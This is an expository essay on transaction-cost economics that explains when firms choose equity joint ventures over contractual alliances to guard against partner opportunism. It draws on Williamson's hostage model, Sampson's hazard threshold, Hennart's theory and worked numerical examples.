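# Equity joint ventures or contractual alliances: choosing a safeguard against partner opportunism

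## What are equity joint ventures and contractual alliances, and how can a partner cheat?

In a strategic alliance, two or more firms work together on a product, technology or market while remaining independent. Some alliances rest on a contract alone. In others, the partners form an equity joint venture, a separate legal entity that they own and govern together. Both forms are common. Sampson (2003), in *The Role of Lawyers in Strategic Alliances*, reports that telecommunications-equipment and microelectronics firms announced 919 alliances in 1996, of which 378 (41%) were equity joint ventures.

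Firms form alliances to get access to skills they lack, speed up development and share its cost. This makes them vulnerable to each other, and much of the economics of alliances concerns that vulnerability. The most influential account is transaction-cost economics, which Ronald Coase began and Oliver Williamson developed from the 1970s. It explains the form of a deal by the parties' costs of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing it.

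### Why the contract has gaps

In March 1999 Ramtron, a chip company in Colorado Springs, and the Japanese electronics group Fujitsu agreed to develop a new generation of ferroelectric memory, a type of chip that keeps its data when the power goes off. Tech Monitor described it as a multi-million-dollar deal. Their *Joint Development Agreement* (1999) scheduled the work to run until the end of 2000, split between Fujitsu's plant in Iwate and Ramtron's own. They attached a plan with milestones, staffing and a budget. They promised to make "best efforts" to meet it, to review it every quarter and to negotiate any changes in good faith.

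That document is careful, but it leaves open much of what decides whether such a project succeeds. Nobody has defined a "best effort". The phrase recurs in the industry, and Fujitsu and the American chip maker AMD promised the same for the target schedule of an earlier manufacturing process. The parties also could not write down in advance what each would owe the other if the new process failed for a reason neither had foreseen.

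Economists call such a contract incomplete because it does not specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Hennart, Silverman and colleagues (2020), in *Transaction Cost Theory*, attribute the gaps to bounded rationality, the limits on what people can foresee and work out even when they have the information. If a firm could foresee every situation without effort or expense, it could write a clause for each, and a contract would always be enough.

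Joint research widens the gaps. A firm can count the engineers its partner sends, but it can hardly see how good they are or how hard they think. It cannot infer this from the results either, because they also depend on luck. *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* (Sampson, 2004) contrasts an alliance to customise software for industrial customers with one to develop next-generation integrated circuits. The partners can specify inputs and outputs far more easily for the software. A firm also cannot take knowledge back once a partner has it, even if a court awards damages or forbids its use.

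### How a partner can cheat

Williamson defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". In an alliance, it means pursuing one's own interest through deceit, shirking or breaching the spirit of the agreement, even where the letter permits it. Critics have long complained that this view of people is bleak and harmful to teach to managers. Hennart, Silverman and colleagues answer that the theory holds even if only a few people cheat some of the time, as long as nobody can tell beforehand who they are. This seems a good answer for alliances, where a firm often has a single partner and so cannot average over honest and dishonest ones.

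In 2009, Verbeke and Greidanus proposed a milder view, called bounded reliability, that most broken commitments come from people who meant them but later took on too much or changed their priorities. For example, a partner might move its best engineers to an urgent product of its own. The other firm loses as much as if the partner had planned this from the start. Honest firms may also disagree about what counts as cheating. Hennart, Silverman and colleagues recount an experiment in which participants learned which side they were on and then read identical testimony from a real lawsuit. Those on the plaintiff's side named a "fair" settlement nearly double what the defendant's side named.

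Opportunism takes three main forms in alliances. The first is leakage, the loss of valuable knowledge to a partner. The risk that the partner then captures the value of that knowledge is called the appropriation hazard. At worst, the partner uses the knowledge to compete with the firm. Leakage can happen without theft, since a firm that lets a partner's engineers visit its plant, or seats its own key staff beside them, may reveal a manufacturing technique without noticing. Partners may also seek knowledge deliberately. Sampson cites research on cross-border alliances in which firms often tried to learn as much as possible while revealing as little as possible.

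Free riding means contributing less than promised while sharing in the joint result. Sampson's example is a firm that saves money by sending its less experienced scientists. Suppose two partners split the results equally, and one of them could assign senior people at an extra cost of $1 million, which would raise the value of the joint result by $1.5 million. Together the partners would gain $500,000, but the firm that pays would get back only $750,000 and lose $250,000. With *n* equal partners, a firm gains from an extra contribution only if the contribution creates more than *n* times what it costs, so the temptation to free ride grows with the number of partners.

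Hold-up means using a partner's dependence to extract better terms. This dependence comes from asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it was made for. Say a supplier spends $100 million on a plant beside its partner's factory, and the plant would be worth $40 million to anyone else. Once the plant is built, the partner can demand a lower price, and the supplier is better off accepting than leaving as long as it keeps more than $40 million of value. The partner can therefore bargain over the $60 million difference. Dependence can also arise when equipment suits a single customer's design, when staff have skills that are useful in only one project, or when a firm has added capacity that it could not fill if the customer left.

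Transaction-cost economists studied hold-up first because they began by asking whether a firm should make a component or buy it. Specific assets are one example of a wider class of contractual hazards (abstract of Oxley's 2009 reprint of *Appropriability hazards and governance in strategic alliances*). In research alliances, leakage and free riding usually matter more than hold-up because partners mainly contribute knowledge.

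Fear of being cheated also does damage, even when no one cheats. A firm that worries about leakage may withhold its best technology and people from the alliance. Sampson notes that this need not strictly breach the contract, but the alliance performs worse, and in an extreme case the partners give up early because neither will contribute what the project needs.

### From licence to joint venture

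*Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances* (Oxley, 1997) places the types of alliance on a spectrum from market to hierarchy. At the market end, independent firms trade with each other and are free to stop. At the hierarchy end, the parties belong to one organisation, and a superior can settle their disputes by giving an order.

The one-way licence is the arrangement closest to an ordinary market transaction. The owner of a technology lets another firm use it in return for fees or royalties, and each firm runs its own business. Ramtron and Fujitsu began this way in December 1995, when Fujitsu took a licence to Ramtron's memory technology. They did not agree to develop anything together until more than three years later.

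Fujitsu and Ramtron's 1999 agreement is a pooling contract, an agreement to combine capabilities and share results without founding a separate entity. Economists also call such a contract between two partners a bilateral contract. Each firm managed the work at its own site, with its own programme manager. Fujitsu supplied equipment for Ramtron to install in Colorado, but still owned it and was to remove it at the end. Other pooling contracts involve more joint management. Under a contract between AMD and the Taiwanese chip maker UMC, an exhibit to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (a quarterly report to American regulators), the leaders of joint working groups hold monthly status meetings.

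A contract of this kind can do a fair amount to limit opportunism. Fujitsu paid Ramtron's development costs each quarter, up to a ceiling, and could end the programme if Ramtron missed a milestone and still hadn't met it by the end of the following quarter. That gave Ramtron a reason not to shirk. Ramtron was protected too, because apart from missed milestones, the contract allowed termination only for insolvency and similar events or for a material default that the other side failed to correct. But milestones work only for things the parties can specify and check, so the problem of incomplete contracts remains.

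With a minority equity stake, one partner buys less than half of the other's shares, usually alongside a contract for the joint work. The partners don't form a new company, and the firm that sold the shares continues to run its own affairs. The investor gets a residual claim, which is the right to a share of what the company is worth after it has met its other obligations, and may also get a seat on the board. Devarakonda and Reuer, in *Safeguarding from the Sharks*, examined 337 such partnerships between biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms from 1990 to 2006. The average stake was about 8%, and the investor had a board seat in only 14% of cases. Investors were half as likely to have one when the two firms' patents overlapped more than average. Devarakonda and Reuer attribute this to a director's access to the company's plans and trade secrets, which an investor in the same field knows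 how to use. If they are right, a board seat meant to protect the investor from opportunism exposes the other firm to leaks of its knowledge.

In an equity joint venture, the partners put cash, licences, equipment or people into a company they jointly own, and a board with members from every partner decides its strategy. Two industrial firms, SICPA Industries and Flex Products, went further than most in sharing control. Their venture's governing committee had equal numbers from each firm, and neither firm had to carry out any task except by "unanimous vote of the Committee", so each had a veto.

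An equity joint venture has its own managers to handle daily work. When the circuit maker Parlex founded a venture with Shanghai Radio Factory, the partners agreed that the venture would appoint and pay a general manager to run it.

A joint venture differs most clearly from a contract in how it handles staff. Read-Rite, a Californian maker of the magnetic heads that read computer disks, set up a Japanese company with Sumitomo Metal Industries in 1991. *Thin-Film Head Joint Venture Between Read-Rite and Sumimoto* (Maleval, 2020) reports that Read-Rite was to hold a small majority, and that the plans included a $72 million investment and a plant near Osaka. Read-Rite also gave the new company a licence at its founding (*Amended and Restated License Agreement*, 1996). Sumitomo supplied most of the staff for daily operations. They were to become employees of the venture as soon as practicable,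 and Sumitomo could not recall any of them without the consent of both the venture's president and the employee. Ramtron and Fujitsu, by contrast, had promised only to negotiate personnel changes in good faith. The Read-Rite clause makes it much harder for a partner to free ride by withdrawing good people later, though it does not stop a partner from sending weaker people in the first place.

The table below compares the four structures. The entries for the pooling contract and the joint venture follow Sampson's comparison, except in the payment row. The other entries are rougher and are based on the agreements and research above.

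| | One-way licence | Pooling contract | Minority equity stake | Equity joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each firm for itself, within the licence | The partners, semi-independently | The board of the firm that sold the shares; the investor may have a seat | A joint board, by consensus |
| Who manages daily work | The licensee | Each partner | Mainly the firm that sold the shares | The venture's own managers |
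| Who owns the assets | The licensor keeps the technology | The partners | Each firm keeps its own | The partners and the venture |
| How partners are paid | Fees or royalties | Shared results, sometimes with funding from one partner | Contract payments and a residual claim | A residual claim on the venture |
| Set-up cost | Lowest | Low | In between | High |
| How the alliance adapts | Each firm alone | Each partner alone, quickly | Mostly each firm alone | All partners together |

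### What the hierarchy adds, and what it costs

The joint venture counts as the more hierarchical form because it has several of the powers that a single firm has over its own operations. It can own assets until the partners dissolve it. Through the board, the partners have a say in who gets promoted and who works on what. The board can also withhold profits. In a venture between the American firm Diodes and Shanghai Kai Hong Electronics, the directors could suspend the distribution of profits to support long-term growth. Sampson regards such a power as a possible way to punish a partner that underperforms, and one that would be harder to enforce under a contract alone. The partners' shares may also serve as hostages, which are things of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its promise.

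An equity joint venture is only partly like a single firm. A chief executive can overrule two quarrelling departments, but no one could overrule SICPA and Flex. The venture's managers may not be fully independent either. Sampson cites a study by Killing in which eight of ten general managers were on the venture's payroll, but four of the ten had a bonus that depended on one parent's results. Ownership by itself also does not remove the incentive to free ride, because a partner with a half share of the profit receives only half of what its own effort adds.

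The same arrangements create what economists call bureaucratic cost. Negotiating the venture, incorporating it and staffing its board cost far more than setting up a pooling contract. Other burdens last as long as the venture does. A change that Ramtron's manager could have made alone in Colorado may have to wait for a board meeting at which both sides agree. Directors may back the research project that suits their own careers or parent company over the one that is best for the venture, and rules that keep staff in line can also discourage them from proposing anything unusual. Sampson expects these burdens to be especially heavy in research, and in her sample of telecommunications alliances, needless bureaucracy did more harm than unchecked opportunism.

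## How do shared ownership and hostages make a promise credible?

A joint venture is worth its extra cost only if it changes how the partners behave. The main argument that it does comes from *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983), an article about buyers and suppliers. Williamson argued that a firm can make others believe its promise by putting something of its own at risk, which he called a hostage. The promise is then a credible commitment, because the firm has arranged things so that it would lose by breaking it.

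Williamson was arguing against a common assumption in law and economics that courts enforce promises cheaply and with a good grasp of the facts. He develops the argument more fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), where he assumes the opposite extreme, that there are no courts and a firm whose partner lets it down can only stop dealing with it. He accepts that real firms always bargain with the law in the background.

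### Why a buyer would post a hostage

In Williamson's model, a buyer orders a product before it knows how much it will value the product, and can cancel later. The supplier has to choose its equipment straight away. It can easily redeploy general-purpose equipment if the buyer cancels. Specialised equipment makes the product more cheaply, but the supplier cannot recover the money invested in it.

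Suppose the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to turn out to be anything from $0 to $100. The supplier spends an unrecoverable $15 on specialised equipment, then another $20 if it makes the product. Once the $15 is spent, the two firms together do best by completing the order whenever the product is worth more than $20 to the buyer.

Without a hostage, the supplier earns nothing from a cancelled order, so revenue from completed orders must also cover the equipment for cancelled ones. The supplier breaks even at a price of $50. At that price the buyer cancels half the time, often when the product is worth well over $20.

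If the buyer agrees to pay the supplier $15 for canceling, the supplier can break even at a price of $35. The buyer must then pay $35 to complete the order or $15 to cancel it, so it completes the order whenever the product is worth more than the $20 difference. The two firms would do the same if they were a single company. The buyer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $17 per order, so it would offer the hostage voluntarily.

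Let *v* be the cost of producing and *k* the sunk cost, both as fractions of the product's highest possible value. Without a hostage, the buyer completes a fraction 1 − *p* of its orders at price *p*, and the supplier breaks even when *p* = *v* + *k*/(1 − *p*). With a hostage of *k* that the supplier receives in full, the price is *v* + *k*.

The hostage also affects which equipment the supplier invests in. If general-purpose equipment could make the product for $45, a buyer with no hostage to offer would choose the $45 product over paying $50, and nobody would invest in the specialised equipment.

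### Should the hostage be worth anything to its holder?

In Williamson's basic model, the ideal hostage is money, because it is valuable to the holder as well as the giver. If the buyer in the example had to destroy $15 when it cancelled an order, instead of paying it to the supplier, the supplier would get no compensation and would need to charge $40. The buyer would then cancel some orders that the firms should complete, and its average gain would fall to about $13.

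The argument for using a hostage that is worthless to its holder is that a valuable one may tempt the holder to cheat. A supplier that receives money on cancellation may try to cause one, for example by withholding information or doing only what the contract literally requires, and this is hard to prove. The supplier may also claim to have spent $15 on specialised equipment when it spent $5, and keep the difference. Even an honest supplier can use gaps in the contract to haggle.

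Williamson describes a king who loves two daughters equally and must offer one as a hostage. He says the king should offer the "ugly" one because the other side has less reason to keep her. But his point is about hostages used only for screening, that is, telling reliable partners from unreliable ones. When the holder also needs protection against a later breach, a hostage it doesn't value leaves it uncompensated. The right choice therefore depends on whether the partners worry more about the giver breaking its promise or the holder seizing the hostage.

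Some businesses have used literal hostages. *A Real Hostage Model* (Klein, 2010) describes research by Randall Morck and Fan Yang on nineteenth-century banks in Shanxi, China. The banks gave insiders few voting rights, but outsiders evidently did not think this share structure was enough, since they could also enslave the insiders' wives and children and hold their relatives hostage.

### Putting both sides at risk

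Williamson's other answer to the risk of seizure is for both firms to make investments they could lose. Suppose each firm in the example buys a product from the other at $35, each has sunk $15 in specialised equipment to make its own product, and both understand that if one order stops, so does the other. A firm that cancels saves $35 on its purchase but loses a $35 sale. These amounts cancel out, so the firm only has to compare the other product's value to it with the $20 it must still spend to make its own. As before, it completes the exchange whenever the product it receives is worth more than $20 to it.

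When two firms trade reciprocally, each keeps its own equipment if the relationship ends, so neither can seize a hostage from the other. Williamson warns that this argument for reciprocal trade holds only when both firms have specialised assets at risk.

One-sided exposure seems dangerous. Rokkan, Heide and Wathne (2002), in *Credible Commitments in Interfirm Relationships*, surveyed 198 matched pairs of building-material manufacturers and distributors. The more a distributor had invested specifically in the relationship, the more opportunism it reported from the manufacturer. Manufacturers' reports on their own conduct showed the same pattern, though more weakly.

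The link was weaker where the firms had a strong norm of seeking joint benefits. Rokkan and colleagues conclude that such a norm reverses the effect, so that the investment restrains the manufacturer. Their estimates better support a weakening than a reversal. In the distributors' reports, the main effect is 0.42, and each extra point on the solidarity scale reduces it by only 0.06. An expectation of future business also weakened the link in the distributors' reports, but not in the manufacturers'.

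Williamson's argument implies that the manufacturers' own specialised investments should have acted as hostages and restrained them, but the survey found no significant association between these investments and the manufacturers' opportunism in either set of reports. This result isn't decisive, because the survey recorded perceptions at a single time, and firms may invest more where they already expect trouble. The researchers also didn't test whether balanced investments work better than one-sided ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a firm with something to lose will behave well.

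### How equity is meant to deter cheating

In a joint venture, a partner's shareholding is part of the hostage. A partner that harms the venture reduces the value of its own residual claim, even if nobody notices the harm. This matters a great deal in research, where effort is hard to observe.

A pooling contract provides some of this incentive. If both partners will use the technology they are developing, a firm that ruins the project also loses access to the results. But the firm may value the results much less than its partner does, or may already have learned what it wanted. A shareholding gives it a stake in the value of the whole venture, including products it would never have made itself.

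A board seat, by contrast, makes cheating easier to detect. Directors see budgets, staffing and plans, and can object before the damage is done. A contract with regular reviews, like the one between Ramtron and Fujitsu, provides fairly similar oversight. A board mainly adds authority, since its members can act without having to prove a breach. But a seat also creates a risk that information will leak.

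The venture can also own equipment and licences that a departing partner must leave behind. These are hostages in Williamson's sense, although their strength depends on any buyout rights. Fujitsu's equipment in Colorado was a weaker hostage because Fujitsu would get it back. But a firm that has trained engineers in a process only one partner uses loses much of that investment when the relationship ends, with or without a joint venture.

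Finally, equity makes the partners less dependent on courts. A judge who cannot tell poor effort from bad luck cannot award damages for poor effort, but it still lowers the value of the partners' shares. Contracts can also keep some disputes out of court. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal supply agreement in which the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company promised to correct any unforeseen unfairness together, and to go to arbitration if they could not agree within 60 days. Shareholders, meanwhile, may still need a court to enforce their voting rights or their claim to profits.

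The most direct evidence on equity as a hostage comes from Japanese carmakers, which often own part of their suppliers. Ahmadjian and Oxley (2006), in *Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, found that carmakers held stakes in the suppliers that would otherwise have been most vulnerable to them. The stake protects the supplier because a carmaker that squeezes it damages its own investment. Where carmakers held no stake, they tended to buy more from suppliers that had committed a larger share of capacity to them. Ahmadjian and Oxley regard these larger purchases as a weaker hostage that may be enough when the hazards are moderate.

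One argument is that a hostage's strength depends on its value, its durability and whether others can observe it. Japanese carmakers' stakes were durable because they were hard to sell, and they came with strong norms of obligation. The evidence fits the hostage theory well. However, it shows where carmakers held stakes, not that the stakes made them behave better. A stake may also be a weaker hostage in a country where an investor can sell it without embarrassment.

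### A simple deterrence condition

The following condition combines these channels. It is an illustration and leaves out a good deal, including the future business that a cheat might lose. A partner has no reason to cheat if

*sL* + *H* + *pD* ≥ *G*

where *G* is its private gain from cheating, *L* is the loss to the joint project, *s* is the partner's share of the project and *H* is the hostage it would forfeit. The last term, *pD*, is the damages it expects to pay: the amount *D* multiplied by the probability *p* of having to pay it.

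Suppose cheating would gain a partner 30 and cost the project 80, with no hostage and no prospect of damages. A partner with a half share would lose 40, so it stays honest. A partner with a one-fifth share would lose only 16 and end up 14 better off, so deterring it would take a hostage worth at least 14.

| Equal partners | Each partner's share of the loss | Smallest hostage that deters |
|---|---|---|
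| 2 | 40 | None |
| 3 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 22 |

As more partners join, ownership therefore deters cheating less and the temptation to free ride grows. In every row, cheating leaves the partners as a group 50 worse off, even after counting the cheater's gain. As the group grows, the hostage has to cover almost all of the cheater's private gain.

Dividing the shares unequally does not solve this. If one of five partners holds 60% and the others 10% each, the largest would lose 48 by cheating and each of the others only 8. Adding partners can help if they make the project more valuable. With five equal partners and a possible loss of 200, each would again have 40 at stake. But a more valuable project may also be more tempting to cheat on.

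Williamson describes a similar problem in franchising, where an outlet that serves passing travellers can cut quality and keep all the savings while the damage to the brand spreads across every outlet. He argues that the franchisees would themselves want someone to inspect them, demand hostages and expel cheats. Such terms protect each outlet from the others, though they can look like the franchisor bullying small businesses. A joint venture with many partners would probably need similar rules on top of its shareholdings.

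A partner that cheats forfeits its hostage only if someone discovers the cheating, whereas its shares lose value either way. If the chance of discovery is one half, the partner with a one-fifth share must post a hostage of 28 instead of 14.

### Hostages in games and experiments

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, analyses hostages with the Trust Game, a standard model in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. For example, an employer may pay to train an employee who could then leave for a better offer. If both are rational and selfish and will never meet again, the employee would leave after training, so the employer refuses to pay for it. Both end up worse off than if the employer had paid and the employee had stayed.

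If the employee first posts a hostage that is lost only by abusing the employer's trust, the employer can safely pay for the training as long as the hostage is worth more to the employee than the extra gain from leaving. In Raub's notation the condition is *K*₂ > *T*₂ − *R*₂, where *K*₂ is the hostage's value to the employee, *T*₂ the payoff from leaving and *R*₂ the payoff from staying. In the joint-venture example, *T*₂ − *R*₂ is 14, the private gain of 30 less the 16 that the partner would lose on its shares.

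In the simple game, an honest person should be willing to post a hostage of any size. Real people are not, which Raub explains by adding bad luck to the game. Even an honest employee may lose the hostage by falling ill, and so will refuse to post one that is too large. The more likely bad luck is, the more employers need a hostage that compensates them, such as a promise to repay training costs. Research ventures also often fail through nobody's fault, so a large shareholding deters cheating but makes a partner pay for failures it did not cause.

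A hostage can also work as a signal. Suppose the employee buys a house near the job. The purchase does not compensate the employer, but it is a greater burden for an employee who expects an outside offer, because living there weakens that person's position in bargaining with the new employer. If the difference is large enough, only employees who mean to stay will buy, so the employer learns their intentions, which it could not observe directly. A hostage that burdens reliable and unreliable people equally gives no such information. Similarly, tying up staff and technology in a joint venture should be especially harmful to a firm that plans to learn its partner's methods and leave. A firm's willingness to do so may therefore reassure its partner before work begins.

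Raub cites several experiments that give the theory some support, including his own with Gideon Keren in *Hostages as a commitment device* (1993). He concludes that trust and cooperation increase strongly when the hostage compensates the other player. This agrees with Williamson's point that money can be better than a worthless hostage. But in a laboratory the experimenter can fix the rules for when a player forfeits the hostage, while business partners have to agree on those rules and trust someone to apply them.

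### Seizure on a pretext, and stakes that are too small

The most serious objection to the theory is that the party holding a hostage will return or keep it according to its own interest at the time, whatever it promised earlier. Raub's simple game avoids the problem by assuming that the giver loses the hostage only after abusing trust, and he acknowledges that he takes the surrounding institution as given. If the hostage is worthless to the holder, the holder has no reason to seize it unfairly, but also has much less reason to take the trouble to enforce the penalty.

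The partners could let an arbitrator or escrow agent decide, but that person would have to work out who cheated, which is the problem that made the contract inadequate in the first place. Shares have an advantage because they lose value without anyone having to decide anything. However, a partner that controls the board could accuse an honest minority partner of underperforming and hold back its profits. Equal control prevents this but can lead to deadlock.

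A stake may also be too small to deter cheating. The average stake in Devarakonda and Reuer's biotechnology partnerships is about 8%. Without other penalties, an 8% stake gives an investor a financial reason not to cheat only if cheating would cost the other company at least 12.5 times what the investor would gain. In the example above, an investor with this stake would lose 6.4 on its shares and gain 30. A large firm may also gain more from leaked knowledge because it can use that knowledge in more products.

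Raub suggests that a hostage may have some effect even when little money is at risk, because people may see posting it as a kindness and return the kindness, or may want to act consistently with a commitment they have made. The Japanese stakes may have worked partly in this way, through the obligations attached to them. If so, a firm cannot expect the same protection from an equally small stake where nobody recognises those obligations.

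## When does transaction-cost theory favour equity over a contract?

Shared ownership can deter cheating and still cost more than it saves. The partners bear the cost of a joint board and slower decisions even if nobody would have cheated under a contract. Transaction-cost theory therefore compares the total cost of each structure. It predicts that firms will match each transaction to the structure that handles its hazards at the lowest cost. Williamson calls this matching discriminating alignment.

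In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) warns that economists can find some transaction cost to explain any arrangement after the fact. To avoid this, he counts only costs that differ between structures and tries to predict a firm's choice from features of the transaction.

### Market, hybrid and hierarchy

In *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991), Williamson compares the market and the hierarchy with a third form, the hybrid, in which firms stay independent but bind themselves to each other for some time. Sampson treats both pooling contracts and equity joint ventures as hybrids.

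The forms differ in incentive intensity, which is how closely people's rewards follow their own results. An independent supplier that cuts its costs keeps the savings, whereas a division manager on a salary keeps few of them. A hierarchy makes up for weaker incentives with administrative control. Senior managers can audit the division, reassign its staff and give orders.

They also differ in how well they adapt to change, which Williamson regards as the central problem of economic organisation. In *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization* (1991), he distinguishes two kinds of adaptation. He takes autonomous adaptation from Friedrich Hayek, who admired how prices let people respond to change without consulting anyone. When the price of a standard memory chip falls, for example, computer makers buy more and some chip makers cut production. He takes coordinated adaptation from Chester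 Barnard, who wrote about how organisations adjust internally. If two plants are developing a process together and the first test chips fail, a new design may help only if both plants switch to it.

Each form also has its own kind of contract law. In a simple market sale, courts enforce the letter of the deal, and the parties need not deal with each other again. A hybrid contract leaves more room to adjust to surprises and often sends disputes to an arbitrator before a court, as the coal agreement between Nevada Power and Northwest Trading did. Courts mostly refuse to intervene in disputes inside a firm, such as what one division should charge another, so management decides them. Williamson calls this legal doctrine forbearance. A joint venture gets only part of its benefit, since its owners are separate firms that can still sue each other.

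| | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive intensity | Strong | Medium | Weak |
| Administrative control | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| Autonomous adaptation | Strong | Medium | Weak |
| Coordinated adaptation | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| Contract law | Courts enforce the letter | Flexible terms, often arbitration | Management settles disputes |

### The cost curves

Williamson expresses this comparison as three curves, *M*(*k*), *X*(*k*) and *H*(*k*), which give the costs of governing a transaction through a market, a hybrid and a hierarchy when the degree of asset specificity is *k*. He assumes that *M*(0) < *X*(0) < *H*(0), so the market is cheapest when assets are not specific at all. He also assumes that *M*′ > *X*′ > *H*′ > 0, so as specificity increases, the market's costs rise fastest and the hierarchy's rise slowest.

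The order of the starting points reflects set-up costs and incentives. When assets are generic, a firm that falls out with its partner can replace it at little cost. The partners therefore gain almost nothing from a hierarchy, but would have to pay to create it and would lose the market's strong incentives. Hennart, Silverman and colleagues describe the hierarchy's set-up costs as high and fixed, and the market's as low or zero. A hybrid is in between, because the partners have to negotiate safeguards but don't have to merge.

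As assets become more specific, costs rise fastest in a market, more slowly in a hybrid and slowest in a hierarchy, because the firms depend more on each other. They can no longer settle a disagreement cheaply by parting, and they need to adapt together more often. In a market, each change can lead to haggling. A hybrid has some procedures for handling changes, and managers in a hierarchy can settle them by giving an order. The hierarchy's costs still rise because managers also find it hard to adapt specialised assets.

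As an invented example, suppose the annual costs in millions of dollars are:

*M* = 2 + 3*k*
*X* = 5 + 1.5*k*
*H* = 11 + 0.5*k*

The hybrid is cheapest between *k* = 2, where it costs the same as the market, and *k* = 6, where it costs the same as the hierarchy.

| Asset specificity *k* | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | Market |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 | Market or hybrid |
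| 4 | 14 | 11 | 13 | Hybrid |
| 6 | 20 | 14 | 14 | Hybrid or hierarchy |
| 8 | 26 | 17 | 15 | Hierarchy |

The theory does not guarantee that the hybrid is the cheapest form over any range. If its fixed cost were 8 instead of 5, it would never be the cheapest, even though the starting points and slopes would keep the same order.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) get a related result from a formal model in which firms cannot specify final production decisions in advance and renegotiation is wasteful. When sunk costs are low, suppliers compete on an ordinary spot market, whatever the asset's specificity. When sunk costs are high, the buyer signs a supply agreement with an independent firm if specificity is low, but owns the asset and employs the supplier if specificity is high. An asset can be expensive to abandon without being tied to one partner, so a firm deciding whether it needs ownership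 should consider both sunk costs and specificity.

### When disturbances squeeze out the hybrid

Williamson argues that hybrids cope worst with frequent disturbances. A firm in a market can respond alone, and a manager in a hierarchy can give an order, but partners in a hybrid need each other's consent, which takes time and lets each demand something in return.

Suppose more frequent disturbances add $1 million to the cost of the market and the hierarchy, but $4 million to the cost of the hybrid. The hybrid now costs 9 + 1.5*k*, so it is cheaper than the market only when *k* is above 4, and cheaper than the hierarchy only when *k* is below 3. No value of *k* satisfies both, so firms should switch directly from market to hierarchy at *k* = 3.6.

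More generally, let *d* be the cost that disturbances add to the hybrid beyond what they add to the other two. The hybrid is then cheapest between *k* = 2 + *d*/1.5 and *k* = 6 − *d*. If *d* is 1.5, the range shrinks to between 3 and 4.5. It disappears when *d* reaches 2.4.

Foss (2007), in *"Disturbances" in Transaction Cost Economics*, finds this argument sketchy and asks why frequency should matter if the partners can anticipate the disturbances. His objection seems right for many ordinary changes. If the price of a raw material moves every week, a contract can link the partners' payments to a published index without any renegotiation. Frequency is a problem when partners know that surprises will come but not what they will be. Foss also notes that almost no empirical work tests whether disturbances make hybrids unstable, and suggests that the conceptual difficulties may be the reason.

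The type of disturbance probably matters more than how many there are when firms choose between an equity joint venture and a contractual alliance. Partners under a pooling contract can each adjust alone, so frequent surprises that affect only one site favour the contract, even when the project is uncertain.

### Sampson's threshold

Sampson uses the same reasoning to compare a pooling contract with an equity joint venture, but replaces asset specificity with the hazard of opportunism, *h*. Under a pooling contract, the cost of opportunism rises with the hazard. A joint venture has higher bureaucratic costs from the start, but its costs rise less as the hazard increases. The pooling contract is therefore better until the hazard reaches a threshold, *h**, where the costs of the two are equal. Above that threshold, the joint venture is better.

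Suppose a pooling contract costs 2 + 2*h* and a joint venture costs 8 + 0.5*h*, where *h* is the hazard. The threshold, where the two cost the same, is then *h*\* = 4. At a hazard of 3.5, wrongly choosing the joint venture costs an extra 0.75. At a hazard of 1, the same mistake costs an extra 4.5. The choice therefore matters more the further a firm is from the threshold.

Sampson assumes that the features of an alliance that make contracting harder do not also make bureaucracy more expensive. This is convenient but doubtful, because a project with many partners and several technologies is harder for a board to run as well as harder to write a contract for. If the joint venture's cost in the example rose by 1 for each unit of hazard instead of 0.5, the threshold would move from 4 to 6. If it rose as fast as the contract's cost, the joint venture would never be worthwhile.

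Hazards also have no natural unit of measurement, so Sampson ranks alliances by their estimated likelihood of becoming joint ventures, given features such as the number of partners and the breadth of the technology. This ranking works only if those features lead firms to choose joint ventures by making contracting difficult. If firms choose joint ventures for another reason, such as pooling equipment, the ranking will partly measure that instead.

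### Hennart and the market for know-how

Jean-François Hennart's *A Transaction Costs Theory of Equity Joint Ventures* (1988) begins with the know-how that firms often want from each other, which is hard to buy. A buyer cannot judge what a secret is worth until it learns the secret, and by then it has less reason to pay. Much know-how is also tacit, meaning that it is a skill people cannot fully write down in a patent or manual. The seller has to send experienced people to teach it, but has little reason to send its best if it is paid a fixed fee.

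If only one firm's contribution is hard to buy, that firm can buy what it needs from the other and own the whole business. For example, a manufacturer with a secret process can set up abroad alone if it can hire local distributors on ordinary terms. Hennart argues that a joint venture makes sense when both contributions are hard to buy, such as the manufacturer's process and a local firm's knowledge of its customers. Each partner is then paid from the venture's profits, so a partner that exaggerates what its knowledge is worth, or teaches it badly, reduces its own income.

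Hennart also explains why neither firm simply buys the other. One reason is that the know-how may be a small part of a large company, so the buyer would have to take on and manage a great deal it didn't want. He calls ventures that combine different contributions "link" joint ventures. In "scale" joint ventures, the partners make similar contributions, often because an efficient plant would produce more than either could use.

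Hennart's account explains well why a joint venture can be better than a licence or a takeover. It explains less clearly why a joint venture should be better than a pooling contract, since partners that share the results of joint research also depend on the quality of each other's teaching. A shareholding seems to be better because it gives each partner a broader stake, which lasts even after that partner has learned what it wanted.

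Partners in a joint venture can also transfer some know-how by contract. Read-Rite, for example, licensed its technology to the company it founded with Sumitomo. In later work summarised by Hennart, Silverman and colleagues, Hennart treats alliances as mixtures of prices and hierarchy rather than as a separate mode of governance. On this view, a firm should ask which exchanges in the alliance need ownership. A licence may be enough for the patents, even if the engineers may need to work for a joint company.

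### Evidence on specificity and uncertainty

Studies of asset specificity support transaction-cost theory better than studies of uncertainty. Robert David and Shin-Kap Han, in *A Systematic Assessment of the Empirical Support for Transaction Cost Economics* (2004), reviewed 308 statistical tests from 63 articles and found that 47% supported the theory. The share was about 60% for asset specificity and about 25% for uncertainty. Counting tests is a crude method because a small study can miss a real effect, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

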